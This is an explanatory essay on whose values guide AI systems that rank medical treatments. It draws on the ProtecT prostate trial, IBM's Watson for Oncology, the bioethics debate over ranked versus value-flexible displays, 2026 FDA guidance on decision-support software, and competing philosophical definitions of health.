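# Whose idea of health should guide an AI system that ranks medical options, and what to do when the patient disagrees

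## How a system ranks medical options

An AI system that ranks medical options uses facts about a patient to order the available treatments from most to least recommended. Some of these systems are built into hospital software, where they are called clinical decision support. Others are chatbots that anyone can use. The ranking depends on medical evidence and on what counts as a good result, which in turn depends on an idea of what health is and how much each part of it matters.

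A man of 62 with prostate cancer that has not spread can have his prostate removed, or his doctors can leave it in place, test his blood regularly, and treat the cancer if it starts to grow. ProtecT, a British trial, randomly assigned 1,643 men to surgery, monitoring or radiotherapy (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023). After about 15 years, prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group and 2.2% of the surgery group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the monitoring group and 4.7% of the surgery group.

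Surgery has its own price. *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*, which sorts ProtecT's participants by the treatment they actually received, puts erectile dysfunction six years on at 85% after surgery. Among men who stayed on monitoring it was 53%, up from 35% at the start. A doctor could defend either choice. (The exact figures will have shifted since. Doctors now use MRI scans that the trial lacked at the outset, and *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the trial's numbers directly to present-day monitoring.)

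### Options, probabilities and values

In decision analysis, a method with medical roots in the 1950s, an analyst lists the options and their possible outcomes, estimates how likely each outcome is, and then finds out how good or bad each would be for the person concerned. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) revisits the method to find where values enter medical AI.

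A system can rank only the treatments, and weigh only the side effects, that someone has entered. Even familiar options need careful descriptions. About six in ten men in the monitoring group of ProtecT, a prostate cancer trial, had surgery or radiotherapy within 15 years, so "monitoring" there means postponing treatment, perhaps permanently, rather than refusing it.

The probabilities must describe what would happen if this patient took the option, which can differ from what happened to the people who took it. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, uses the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. If patients who go without statins are sicker to begin with, a simple comparison of medical records will make the drug look better than it is. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they usually estimate an average effect on one outcome, such as strokes, and do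 not show how a given patient would weigh that effect against muscle pain.

Values enter as utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is to someone, and for states of health the scale usually runs from 0 for death to 1 for full health. (Quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, multiply the same numbers by time.) The expected-utility rule joins the pieces:

score of an option = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

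The system scores each option by its expected utility and ranks the highest score first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic definition of expected utility as the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is.

Invented utilities can illustrate the rule in the prostate case. Suppose life with neither spread nor erectile dysfunction counts as 1, spread subtracts 0.5, erectile dysfunction subtracts 0.05, and the losses add up when a man has both. Monitoring then scores 1 − (0.094 × 0.5) − (0.53 × 0.05) = 0.927. Surgery scores 1 − (0.047 × 0.5) − (0.85 × 0.05) = 0.934 and ranks first. For a man with the same probabilities but for whom erectile dysfunction subtracts 0.10, monitoring ranks first, with 0.900 against 0.892 for surgery. Surgery ranks first only if a man regards spread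 as more than about seven times as bad as erectile dysfunction. This crude calculation leaves out death, urinary leakage and the worry of living with an untreated cancer, and it combines six-year figures with fifteen-year ones.

People do seem to differ in this way. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, put a comparable choice to 37 healthy volunteers, all firefighters or business executives. For cancer of the larynx, radiation preserved the voice and surgery gave better odds of survival. An expected-utility analysis of their answers suggested that about one in five would choose radiation. Wise, Fried and colleagues, in *Speech and Survival*, objected that none of the volunteers had the disease, which limits what the study can show about people who do. The objection is a good reason to distrust the one-in-five figure, but it gives much less reason to think that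 real patients would all choose the treatment with the better odds of survival.

### Why a better prediction is not yet a recommendation

A lot of medical AI estimates a probability, such as the probability that a patient has sepsis or will get worse. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, explain why improving that estimate may not change the treatment decision. Suppose p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the benefit of treating someone who has it, and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. Expected utility favours treating over not treating when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is above H / (H + B).

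If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold for treating is a 10% risk. A new model that corrects a patient's risk from 25% to 40% may be far more accurate than the old one, but treatment is the right choice at either risk. Another patient may dread the side effects so much that the harm is half as large as the benefit. This patient's threshold is about 33%, so a 25% risk is a reason to hold off.

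No prediction, however good, includes the harm (H) or benefit (B) of treatment. A program that recommends treatment therefore applies a threshold, which reflects a judgement about harms and benefits even if nobody made it deliberately. Guidelines also use thresholds. Weisenthal gives the example of a rule that recommends statins to everyone whose cardiovascular risk exceeds 10%, and points out that a single cut-off may not fit an individual patient's preferences.

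The value judgement behind a ranking is easy to miss when everyone shares it. Yu and colleagues describe an eight-year-old who is very short, makes almost no growth hormone and has a mutation that explains why. They expect no controversy about giving him the hormone. Their other patient is a 14-year-old boy at the tenth percentile for height, with a hormone level near the normal range and no known cause for being short. His doctor may weigh two years of daily injections and rare adverse effects against little or no extra height. The boy may think even two centimetres is worth it, and the insurer may disagree with both. A more accurate forecast of his adult height would help all three, but they could still disagree.

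Sengupta and Panda go further and doubt that doctors should use the expected-utility rule at all. What a patient feels passes through the patient's own report, the clinician's understanding and the medical record, and each step adds noise. When the noise is larger than the gap between two options, a small error flips the recommendation. In the prostate calculation above, lowering the utility of life with erectile dysfunction from 0.95 to 0.92 is enough to put monitoring ahead of surgery. Sengupta and Panda prefer rules that need only an ordering of priorities, or that reject any option below a minimum standard. This seems sensible for close calls, and patients don't have to give exact utilities. But somebody still has to make the value judgments about which priority comes first and where to set the minimum.

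### Where the values sit in three kinds of system

A system can rank options without an explicit list of utilities. Where to look for its values depends on how its developers built it.

A set of if–then rules is the easiest design to inspect. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such systems, whose logic a doctor can follow, with machine learning, which finds patterns in large datasets and is often opaque. The values in a rule-based ranker lie in its thresholds, the order of its rules, and choices that look purely technical. Yu and colleagues give the example of the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test, which doctors use in deciding, among other things, who may have a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting for whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimate closer to the measured value.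 Putting accuracy ahead of other aims was a value judgement. Major hospitals began to challenge the practice in 2020, partly over delays in transplant eligibility, and a national task force later recommended an equation without race.

Developers can also train a model on specialists' recommendations instead of writing rules, as IBM did with Watson for Oncology. Such a model learns the specialists' priorities along with their knowledge. Weisenthal imagines a community of doctors who prescribe statins based on cholesterol level alone. A model that copied these doctors perfectly would not consider whether their patients later had heart attacks, let alone how the patients felt about the side effects.

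A model can learn from results instead. In reinforcement learning, the developer defines a reward, a number that rises when things go well. The computer then searches for a policy, which is a rule that matches treatments to patients' characteristics, to earn the most reward on average. The reward serves as the utility, so whoever defines it sets the values. If it counts only strokes and heart attacks, the policy will favour statins even for people who would accept some extra risk to avoid muscle pain. Weisenthal adds that the method usually applies one set of utilities to everybody, which in effect assumes a standard patient.

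A computer can learn chess well by trial and error, but doctors cannot ethically try out treatments on patients in the same way outside a formal trial, so developers reweight records of past care instead. If doctors gave statins to one in four patients of a certain type, each treated patient counts four times when the developer estimates the effect of treating everyone of that type. This correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the data alone. Some developers also add a penalty for straying from usual practice, and the size of that penalty is another value judgement. Weisenthal suggests that a good clinician sets it to zero for a patient who wants to avoid side effects above all else.

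Developers set a language model's values less directly. They first train the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. They then hire people to write good answers for it to imitate, and others to rank its answers. They use the rankings to build a reward, and train the model further to score well on it. Yu and colleagues note how few people this can take. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, one of GPT-4's predecessors. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

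According to Weisenthal, this reward is a problem for medicine because it measures how much a person likes the answer, not how the patient fares. If the raters came mostly from a community keen on diet and exercise, the model would tend to favour diet and exercise over statins, even though the drugs would work as well as before. Weisenthal infers this from how the training works and did not measure it in any particular chatbot. Isaac Kohane, who wrote the 2024 paper with Yu, argues in Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* that human feedback raises a deeper ethical problem than biased data does, because it teaches a model whose perspective to put first.

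Instructions given after training also affect a language model's answers. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the 14-year-old boy and told it to answer as his doctor, then as the insurance company, then as his parents, to illustrate how easily a user can steer the values in its answers. This makes a language model the hardest of these systems to check. A hospital can read a rule or ask a developer for the reward function, but a language model has no written equivalent, so the hospital has to test it on cases.

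### Shared decision-making and the principles of medical ethics

Clinicians and patients can already use shared decision-making for choices like the one about the prostate. The clinician explains the evidence, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose together. The aim is an informed preference, which is what the patient wants after understanding the options, their likely results and the uncertainty. Giorgetti and colleagues write that the practice especially suits cases where two or more options are medically reasonable. They also report that clinicians often skip it because they lack time or training.

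A doctor who guesses what a patient prefers, perhaps to save time, can guess wrong. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* found that 20% of patients would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, while 46% of clinicians thought their patients would. Giorgetti and colleagues worry about doctors who pursue the longest life when the patient would prefer a better one. In this study, the clinicians made the opposite mistake and overestimated patients' willingness to accept a shorter life.

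Most of the field weighs the wider ethical considerations using four principles that the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. Autonomy is respect for the patient's choice, beneficence means doing the patient good, nonmaleficence means avoiding harm, and justice concerns fairness to everyone else who needs care. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* extends the duty to avoid harm to developers and technology companies. For the man of 62, beneficence might favour the operation, because it halves the chance that the cancer will spread. Nonmaleficence is a reason for the surgeon to hesitate, because the operation may leave the man impotent and the cancer would probably never kill him even without it.

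The four have no fixed order. A doctor can weigh them case by case with the patient in the room, but someone who programs a ranking has to weigh them beforehand, for patients they will never meet. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes this as an opportunity, because acting in a patient's best interests always requires some view of well-being, which people dispute, and developers can state openly the view that doctors otherwise leave unspoken. This is plausible for systems built on rules or rewards, but less so for a language model, whose developers may never have written such a view down.

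Arguments about a ranking often mix up questions that can have different answers. One is what health is. A third of the men on monitoring had erectile dysfunction at the start, which one could call a loss of health or an ordinary part of getting older. A system that scores only survival and the cancer's spread in effect doesn't count it as part of health. Another question is who should decide what counts as health: the patient, his urologist, the public or the insurer. A urologist knows far more about prostates than the patient does, but that doesn't obviously give the urologist any special authority on how much sex should matter to him.

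The last is how much health should count relative to a person's other aims. The man may agree with his surgeon about what health is and that surgery would be best for his health, but put the operation off because his wife is ill and he looks after her.

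## Whether to rank the options at all

Software for the 62-year-old man with prostate cancer could present his options in different ways. It could rank surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring from best to worst. It could describe all three and leave the ranking to him and his urologist. Or it could give several rankings, such as one for men who mainly fear the cancer spreading and another for men who mainly want to keep their sex lives. Much of the debate about these designs grew out of one product, IBM's Watson for Oncology.

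### What Watson for Oncology did

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as a tool for choosing cancer treatments. The software took a patient's details, such as age, type of cancer and test results, from the medical record for the doctor to check. It then sorted treatments into recommended (green), alternatives (orange) and not recommended (red). The doctor could also open published studies and information on side effects.

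Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a republished investigation by the news outlet STAT, traced Watson's ranking of treatments to a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatment each kind of patient should get. IBM's marketing gave the impression that the ranking came from a vast body of research, but Watson searched the literature only for studies to display beside recommendations the physicians had already supplied. The physicians also gave it real cases from their hospital, though it did not learn from those cases which patients had lived longer.

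STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists train the system on bladder cancer. The group had to choose colours for the treatment options of patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cures such patients, and the radiation oncologist wondered whether any option should be green without evidence, but the group still assigned the colours. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the result of long experience.

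Doctors elsewhere didn't always share that bias. Oncologists at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. In other countries, agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers. A Taiwanese hospital executive said his patients often received lower doses than American patients, to limit side effects. That may partly reflect a difference in values. Even 96% agreement only means that Watson picked what the local doctors would have picked, not that patients did better or wanted the treatment.

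Watson may also have made plain medical mistakes. Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised* relays press reports about an internal presentation in which the system recommended a drug for a man with severe bleeding, although the drug's label warns against giving it to such patients. This account is second-hand, and such a mistake is a separate problem from the one about values, because no patient's priorities would make the drug a good idea.

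In January 2022 IBM announced it was selling the data and analytics business of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The unit reportedly took in $1 billion a year but had not made a profit (AIwire, *IBM Watson Health Finally Sold by IBM After 11 Months of Rumors*, 2022). IBM did not list Watson for Oncology among the assets in the sale. The new owner named the business Merative (Medtech Insight, *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*).

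### McDougall's argument against fixed rankings

While hospitals were still using Watson, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that software of this kind threatens shared decision-making. The argument of McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The best treatment depends partly on the patient's values. Of two people with the same terminal cancer, one may choose palliative care and the other more chemotherapy.
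2. Watson ranks treatments by a single value, which McDougall takes to be living as long as possible, whoever the patient is.
3. The display does not prompt doctors or patients to notice that a value is involved, so they may take the top option for the correct answer.
4. Respect for autonomy requires the patient's own values to drive the ranking. Discussing them afterwards, in reaction to a finished list, is not enough.

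McDougall concludes that medicine, after decades of moving away from "doctor knows best", could return to paternalism with a computer in the doctor's place. A system that made only one recommendation would worry her even more.

STAT's reporting complicates the claim that Watson favoured long life. McDougall describes the options as ranked by disease-free survival, which is roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back. This differs from lifespan, since a treatment can delay a relapse without lengthening life. If STAT is right, the ranking instead reflected whatever mixture of priorities the New York oncologists had. That would make the problem of hidden values worse, because IBM could easily have told users that the options were ranked by survival, but nobody could have written an honest label for that mixture.

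The claim that a later discussion is not enough is harder to defend. The doctor who ran the Watson programme at Gil Medical Center in South Korea told STAT that patients went home with a packet of possible treatments and scientific articles, which they could use to disagree with their doctors. That sounds like more involvement than many patients get. But patients there also sat in a room with five doctors and a large screen that could display a survival rate beside the recommended treatment. The same doctor thought a senior colleague who kept pushing for another treatment despite such figures would be humiliated. A patient who cared about something other than survival might find it just as hard to keep disagreeing.

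McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which can rank the options by the particular patient's values. She contrasts this with value-sensitive design, an established method in which engineers find out whom a technology will affect and what those people care about, then build it accordingly. That method usually looks for values that a group shares, but patients with the same disease often have different values. Her example to follow is urban planning software whose designers knew that the people affected were in bitter dispute, so they let each side state its own values and judge the plans by them.

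A value-flexible system for prostate cancer would ask the patient how bad the cancer spreading would be for him compared with erectile dysfunction before ranking surgery or monitoring first. Asking this in a way that gets a reliable answer is difficult. McDougall also leaves open whether such a system could keep up with priorities that change as an illness progresses.

### Di Nucci's three objections

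In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that the alarm is misplaced. His first objection is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. He defines AI as imitating the creative things people do, and machine learning as handling computations too large for people. In his view, Watson does only machine learning, so calling it AI makes it sound scarier than it is.

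This objection fails because McDougall's argument applies to any ranking that has fixed values and a display that hides them. A card on the clinic wall that listed treatments in green, orange and red would raise the same worry.

Di Nucci also argues that McDougall overlooks the promise of personalised medicine. Machine learning can take in enormous amounts of data about individuals, so in his view it is better placed than an overworked oncologist to take account of each patient's wishes. He adds that a general argument about AI shouldn't rest on one version of one company's product.

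He is right about that last point, and it limits what anyone can conclude from Watson. But McDougall would agree that software could respond to individual values, because that is what she proposes. Di Nucci also treats two kinds of personalisation as one. Data from a million patients might show which drug works best against a tumour with a certain mutation, but not how much this patient minds losing the feeling in her fingers, unless somebody has asked her or found a way to predict her answer.

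His remaining objection, and the most serious, is that Watson gives advice while the clinician and patient make the decision. Respect for autonomy requires patients to take part in that decision, but not in producing the evidence. He also points out that doctors have always been able to pressure patients by how they present the options, and suspects that people worry about this only once a machine does it.

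The distinction holds for a probability. "Surgery roughly halves the chance that the cancer will spread" is evidence, whatever the patient wants, but "Surgery first, monitoring second" includes a judgement about how much each outcome matters. Di Nucci therefore shows that Watson did not take the decision away from patients, but he does not show that its ranking was only evidence. In practice, advice can also come close to settling the decision. STAT reported that a hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Its patients may well have been better off than before, when generalists with little cancer training treated them, but the suggestions reflected New York's priorities as well as its expertise.

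Di Nucci worries that if a system includes the patient's wishes in its calculation, as McDougall proposes, the advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical. Watson's advice was never purely medical, but the point about opacity is good. A woman who finds chemotherapy at the bottom of her list needs to know whether it ranks low because it works badly against her cancer or because she said she dreaded nausea. A developer can deal with this by showing the likely results of each treatment separately from the ranking.

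### How to test a ranking's effect on autonomy

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, returned to the dispute using the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's more precise account of autonomy. Pugh separates decisional autonomy, which concerns how a person reaches a decision, from practical autonomy, which concerns whether the person can act on it. Debrabander and Mertes argue that the way Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produces its knowledge might affect practical autonomy.

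The bladder cancer session gives a possible example of each. A patient who sees a treatment in green may believe that research has proved it best, when three doctors settled on it because evidence was lacking. And if the trainers leave a treatment out, a patient who would have wanted it may never get to choose it. This weakens Di Nucci's defence of Watson as a mere adviser, because people decide based on what their advisers have led them to believe.

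Debrabander and Mertes also propose measuring the effect by value-congruence, the match between what patients choose and what they care about. Researchers can use this measure to study patient decision aids, such as leaflets and websites that explain treatments, and it would work for rankings too. A hospital could ask patients about their priorities, show half of them a ranked list and the other half the same facts unranked, and compare how often the patients in each group made choices that fit their priorities. If the ranked group did worse, that would support McDougall. If it did equally well or better, Di Nucci would have the stronger case, at least for that system and those patients.

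They treat value flexibility as something designers can work on within value-sensitive design rather than as a rival to it. On their account, Pugh's theory clarifies the concept of autonomy, value-congruence provides the test, and designers could then use a group of technical options to build autonomy into the software. This seems right, because a group can share the value that software should allow for differences between patients.

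### The case for ranking

An unranked list leaves the patient to do the sorting, a problem McDougall says little about. Gerdes, in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, imagines a patient who receives the treatments in scrambled order so that nothing sways the choice. The patient asks the doctor whether B is better than C, then A, then D. With six treatments, it takes five such comparisons to find a favourite and fifteen to compare every pair. A frightened and exhausted person may give up, which is also a loss of autonomy.

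Gerdes's example of a better arrangement is XDECIDE, a system for choosing cancer treatments. The software ranks the options using patient registries and published research, and human experts discuss the ranking. The patient and the oncologist then receive a report through a website, where each can suggest a preferred treatment. Gerdes accepts that the order of the options nudges the patient, but considers the nudge justifiable because it reflects what a rational person would consider to be in their own best interest.

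That justification works only if rational people would agree on the order, and in the prostate case they may not. Overload is also less of a problem for the many men in this position who have only three options. Gerdes's argument is strongest for patients who face a long list of drugs, several of them plainly worse than the rest. A developer can shorten such a list without favoring one set of values, because a treatment with worse results than another on every outcome is the worse choice whatever the patient values.

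Doctors aren't a neutral alternative to software, because they rely on clinical trials whose designers choose the endpoints, the results a trial measures. A patient who hears that a drug "works" may not realise that it has been shown to shrink tumours but not to lengthen lives. A doctor can pass on the priorities behind such an endpoint without the doctor or the patient noticing. Software could do better if its developer openly stated the priorities behind its rankings, which IBM didn't do with Watson.

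### Comparing the displays

The table shows what each design reveals and hides. Its last column is an informed guess, because none of the writers in this debate measured how much an option's position on the page affects what patients choose.

| Display | What doctor and patient can see | What stays hidden | Likely effect of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | The system's first choice | The alternatives, and the values that ruled them out | Very strong, since there is nothing to compare it with |
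| One ranked list, same values for everyone | The options and their order | The values behind the order, unless the developer prints them | Strong, since the top option looks like the correct answer |
| Unordered list | The options and their likely results | Which option suits which priorities | Weaker, although some option still has to come first on the page |
| Several lists under different values | How the order changes with a person's priorities | Priorities that the developer did not think of | Moderate, since the first list may look like the normal one |
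| One list based on this patient's values | An order that fits what the patient said | Whether an option ranks low because of the evidence or because of the patient's answers | Strong, and harmful if the system misunderstood the patient |

The best display depends on how much the order changes with patients' values, which a developer can check. If the system has explicit weights, the developer can rerun the ranking across the range of weights that real patients might hold. If the same treatment always ranks first, a ranked list saves effort and does little harm. This is probably true for the eight-year-old who makes almost no growth hormone. If the top treatment changes, the patient should see where it changes. For the prostate calculation, that would take one sentence on how bad a patient must consider the spread of cancer, compared with erectile dysfunction, for surgery to rank first.

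Several lists can bring back the overload that ranking was meant to relieve. A patient can probably use at most two or three in a short appointment, each with a plain label such as "if avoiding side effects matters most to you".

Doctors can trust even a well-labelled list too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a computer suggests without enough thought. Gerdes cites a study that found this bias in radiologists of every experience level when they read mammograms, although the most experienced overruled the software's mistakes more often. Choosing a treatment is a different task from reading a scan, but a tired urologist at the end of a clinic has at least as much reason to accept the top-ranked option.

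### What US guidance allows

In the United States, the choice of display can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some clinical decision support software from that category, and so from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

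In 2022, the FDA interpreted the condition about recommendations to require a list of options, so software that produced a single answer counted as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this approach difficult to implement in clinics. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) links the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation.

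According to FDA's March slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a list of options meets the condition, whether or not it is prioritised. The new position is slightly awkward because a single specific output still fails the condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog calls the change "a bit confusing" in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

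FDA and McDougall both see more risk in a lone recommendation than in a list, but FDA, unlike McDougall, does not distinguish ranked lists from unranked ones. The full guidance, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), recommends that developers describe their data, general method and validation results. It also suggests helping doctors understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. The recommended disclosures do not include how much each outcome counted towards the ranking, so a hospital will have to ask for that information.

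Watson's coloured list would probably have met the condition about recommendations, but it might not have met the one about independent review. A Korean surgeon told STAT that Watson sometimes suggested a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes. The supporting study it displayed covered patients whose cancer had reached them. He could find no explanation for why the software had suggested the drug for his patient.

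Software that makes recommendations directly to patients meets the definition of a device, although under other policies FDA does not enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. A developer who lets patients enter their own values and see the list change may therefore face stricter rules than one who shows doctors a fixed ranking.

The FDA gives examples of software with one clinically appropriate output, but no general test for when only one output is appropriate. In one example, the software recommends a treatment plan for cognitive impairment and takes the patient's preferences into account. In another, it assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, based on their history, how long they have had symptoms and what the doctor found. Two people with identical records could reasonably want different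 care, depending on how they weigh continuing pain against the risks of an operation, but the example doesn't require the software to collect their preferences.

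## Choosing a conception of health

A developer who decides to rank medical options must next decide what makes one result better than another. The obvious criterion is better health, which requires a definition of health. Five definitions cover most of the debate. They equate health with normal bodily function, freedom from harmful dysfunction, complete well-being, the ability to reach one's vital goals, or the ability to adapt and manage one's own life. A ranking system would maximise a different quantity under each definition.

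Philosophers have mostly argued about whether values belong in the definition of health. Naturalists think biology alone determines whether a condition is a disease. Normativists think that calling a condition a disease partly means judging it to be bad. If the naturalists are right, a developer could take the definition of health from science and leave value judgements for later steps.

### Health as normal function

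The most discussed naturalist theory is Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, builds it from four definitions, which run roughly as follows:

1. A reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design. In practice this means an age group of one sex of a species.
2. The normal function of a body part is whatever it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
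3. An individual is healthy when every part is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is an internal state that pushes one of these abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse uses "disease" broadly enough to cover injuries, birth defects, deafness and warts. He also adds a clause to include damage that the environment does to almost everybody, such as lung irritation from pollution, which would otherwise count as normal.

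His best argument is that the theory explains which conditions doctors list as diseases. They list haemophilia because human blood typically clots, but not the inability to regrow a lost limb or make vitamin C, because human bodies typically do neither. How much a condition harms someone explains the lists much less well. Being short can trouble a person far more than a mild allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. On this account, the 14-year-old boy at the tenth percentile for height is healthy, even if his height bothers him a lot.

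A system that used this conception would favour the option that leaves the patient with the fewest and smallest shortfalls in function compared with people of the same age and sex.

The weak point of Boorse's theory is its choice of whom to compare a person with. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, points out that a testosterone level typical of men is a sign of disease in a woman, so the theory can't compare everyone with the whole species. But if heavy drinkers had their own reference class, their damaged livers would count as healthy because they are typical of that class. Boorse needs a rule that allows women as a reference class but not heavy drinkers. He can't exclude heavy drinkers for being ill, because the theory is supposed to determine who is ill.

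Boorse requires a reference class to be natural and to have a uniform functional design. Kingma finds that none of these criteria rules out classes of people with a medical condition. People with Down's syndrome also occur in nature and resemble each other in ways that doctors easily recognise. Appealing to evolution to separate designs from accidents doesn't help, because natural selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia.

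Kingma's test case is homosexuality. Boorse counts it as a disease because it interferes with reproduction, though he denies that this makes it bad or that anyone ought to treat it. If sexual orientation joins age and sex on the list of reference classes, homosexuality becomes healthy. Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are the ones that the concept of health involves. He has written that choosing wood over concrete for a house is a value judgement, but that this doesn't make "wood" a value-laden concept. Kingma accepts the reply but says that somebody still has to decide which theory is about health, Boorse's or the one that adds sexual orientation, and that no biological fact decides this.

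Defenders of the theory have since tried to pick the classes by their effects on survival and reproduction alone, which would keep values out. Even if they succeed, a developer still has to decide how far below average counts as diseased. Boorse says this line is a convention. *Wherein is the concept of disease normative?* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2021) puts the usual line at the lowest 5% for a person's age and sex. If the erectile dysfunction that a third of ProtecT's monitored men already had is typical of men in their sixties, most of them fall above a 5% line and count as having lost no health. One proposed repair draws the line where the consequences become bad, meaning where a condition significantly reduces an activity that is standard for the species. Sex would presumably qualify, but someone has to decide which activities are standard, and Kingma doubts that facts alone can settle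 that.

### Adding harm to the definition

Everyone has some dead cells, which no longer perform their function, so on Boorse's theory everyone has some disease. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt considered this absurd. In *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, Boorse (2024) repeats his earlier answer that we all have some pathology but are not all ill. This answer is coherent, but a system that maximised normal function would have to give some weight to every harmless flaw it could find.

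Jerome Wakefield counts a condition as a disorder only if it is a harmful dysfunction. Some part of the body or mind must fail to perform its biological function, and the failure must harm the person. Wakefield regards the dysfunction as a matter of fact. He judges the harm by the values of the person's society, as Amoretti and Lalumera explain. A system that followed him would minimise this kind of harm and ignore harmless dysfunctions.

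Wakefield's analysis makes good sense of the American Psychiatric Association's decision in 1973 to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Psychiatrists did not need to settle whether it involved a biological dysfunction if they could agree that it was harmless.

Boorse objects that medicine recognises many harmless diseases. Citing a pathology textbook, he says that close to half of all people have some emphysema, a form of lung damage, mostly without symptoms. When a survey asked adults whether a doctor had ever told them they had emphysema, only 18 per 1,000 said yes. Wakefield replies that a person with a diseased part can still be healthy as a whole. Boorse says this makes no sense to him, because someone with a diseased pancreas has pancreatic disease.

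Boorse probably has the better case about how doctors use the word. But the harm requirement is an improvement for ranking treatments, since nobody should have an operation for emphysema they will never notice. The problem is relying on society's standards to judge harm. Before 1973 many people would have called homosexuality harmful, and a system that used their standards would have repeated their mistake.

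Values can also get into a definition that doesn't mention them. Amoretti and Lalumera call this weak normativism, and argue that it is a form of naturalism with its values made explicit. Their example is a blood pressure of 140 over 90. If trials show that treating people at this level does more good than harm, doctors may decide to call it a disease. But a woman with this reading may feel well and do everything she wants to do. A strong normativist, who looks for harm to the individual, would say she has no disease.

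Their other example is prostate cancer. Men with slow-growing tumours used to hear that they scored 6 out of 10, which sounded like an intermediate risk. In 2014 a conference of specialists introduced a new scale, partly to spare these men needless fear and treatment.

### Starting from the person's life

The World Health Organization (WHO) defined health far more broadly in 1948, as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being" and not just the absence of disease. A system using this definition would have to maximise all three kinds of well-being together. (Some people want to add spiritual well-being.) Lalumera (2025) notes in *Health Concepts in Medicine and the Role of Philosophy* that the definition gave the new organisation grounds to act on poverty and education. The definition also draws attention to things that affect how long people live but don't appear in a scan,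 such as income and friendships.

Critics object that nobody is ever completely well, but this matters less for ranking treatments than for defining health. In *Rethinking Health*, Schroeder uses tallness to illustrate how a comparison can be more basic than a category. A tall building is one that is taller than most of the buildings around it. If health works the same way, a system could determine which treatment brings more well-being without describing complete well-being.

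The objection that the definition includes too much is harder to answer. Between 1971 and 1982, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American study, tried to measure health in this broad way. According to Lalumera, its approach counted the loss of a loved one as a decline in health even if the person's body and mind were unchanged. The different kinds of well-being can also conflict, a point Boorse makes about every attempt to define health as more than freedom from disease. One person can't become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter that their body allows, and the idea of health gives no reason to prefer either. A developer who adopts the WHO definition therefore needs some other basis for weighting the different kinds of well-being.

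Nordenfelt considers a person healthy if, in standard circumstances, they can reach their vital goals, meaning the goals they must reach to be at least minimally happy. An AI system that adopted his conception would try to maximise this ability. The conception's main advantage is that it explains why the same loss can matter so differently to two people. Numb fingers, for example, may ruin a violinist's life but only annoy a teacher.

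It also raises the question of whether to treat the person or change their surroundings. Amoretti and Lalumera discuss an example from the philosopher Rachel Cooper, of a wheelchair user who struggles in a town without ramps but would do well in a town that had them. A system that maximised the ability to reach goals might well rank a ramp above any treatment, but only if ramps were among the options it was given.

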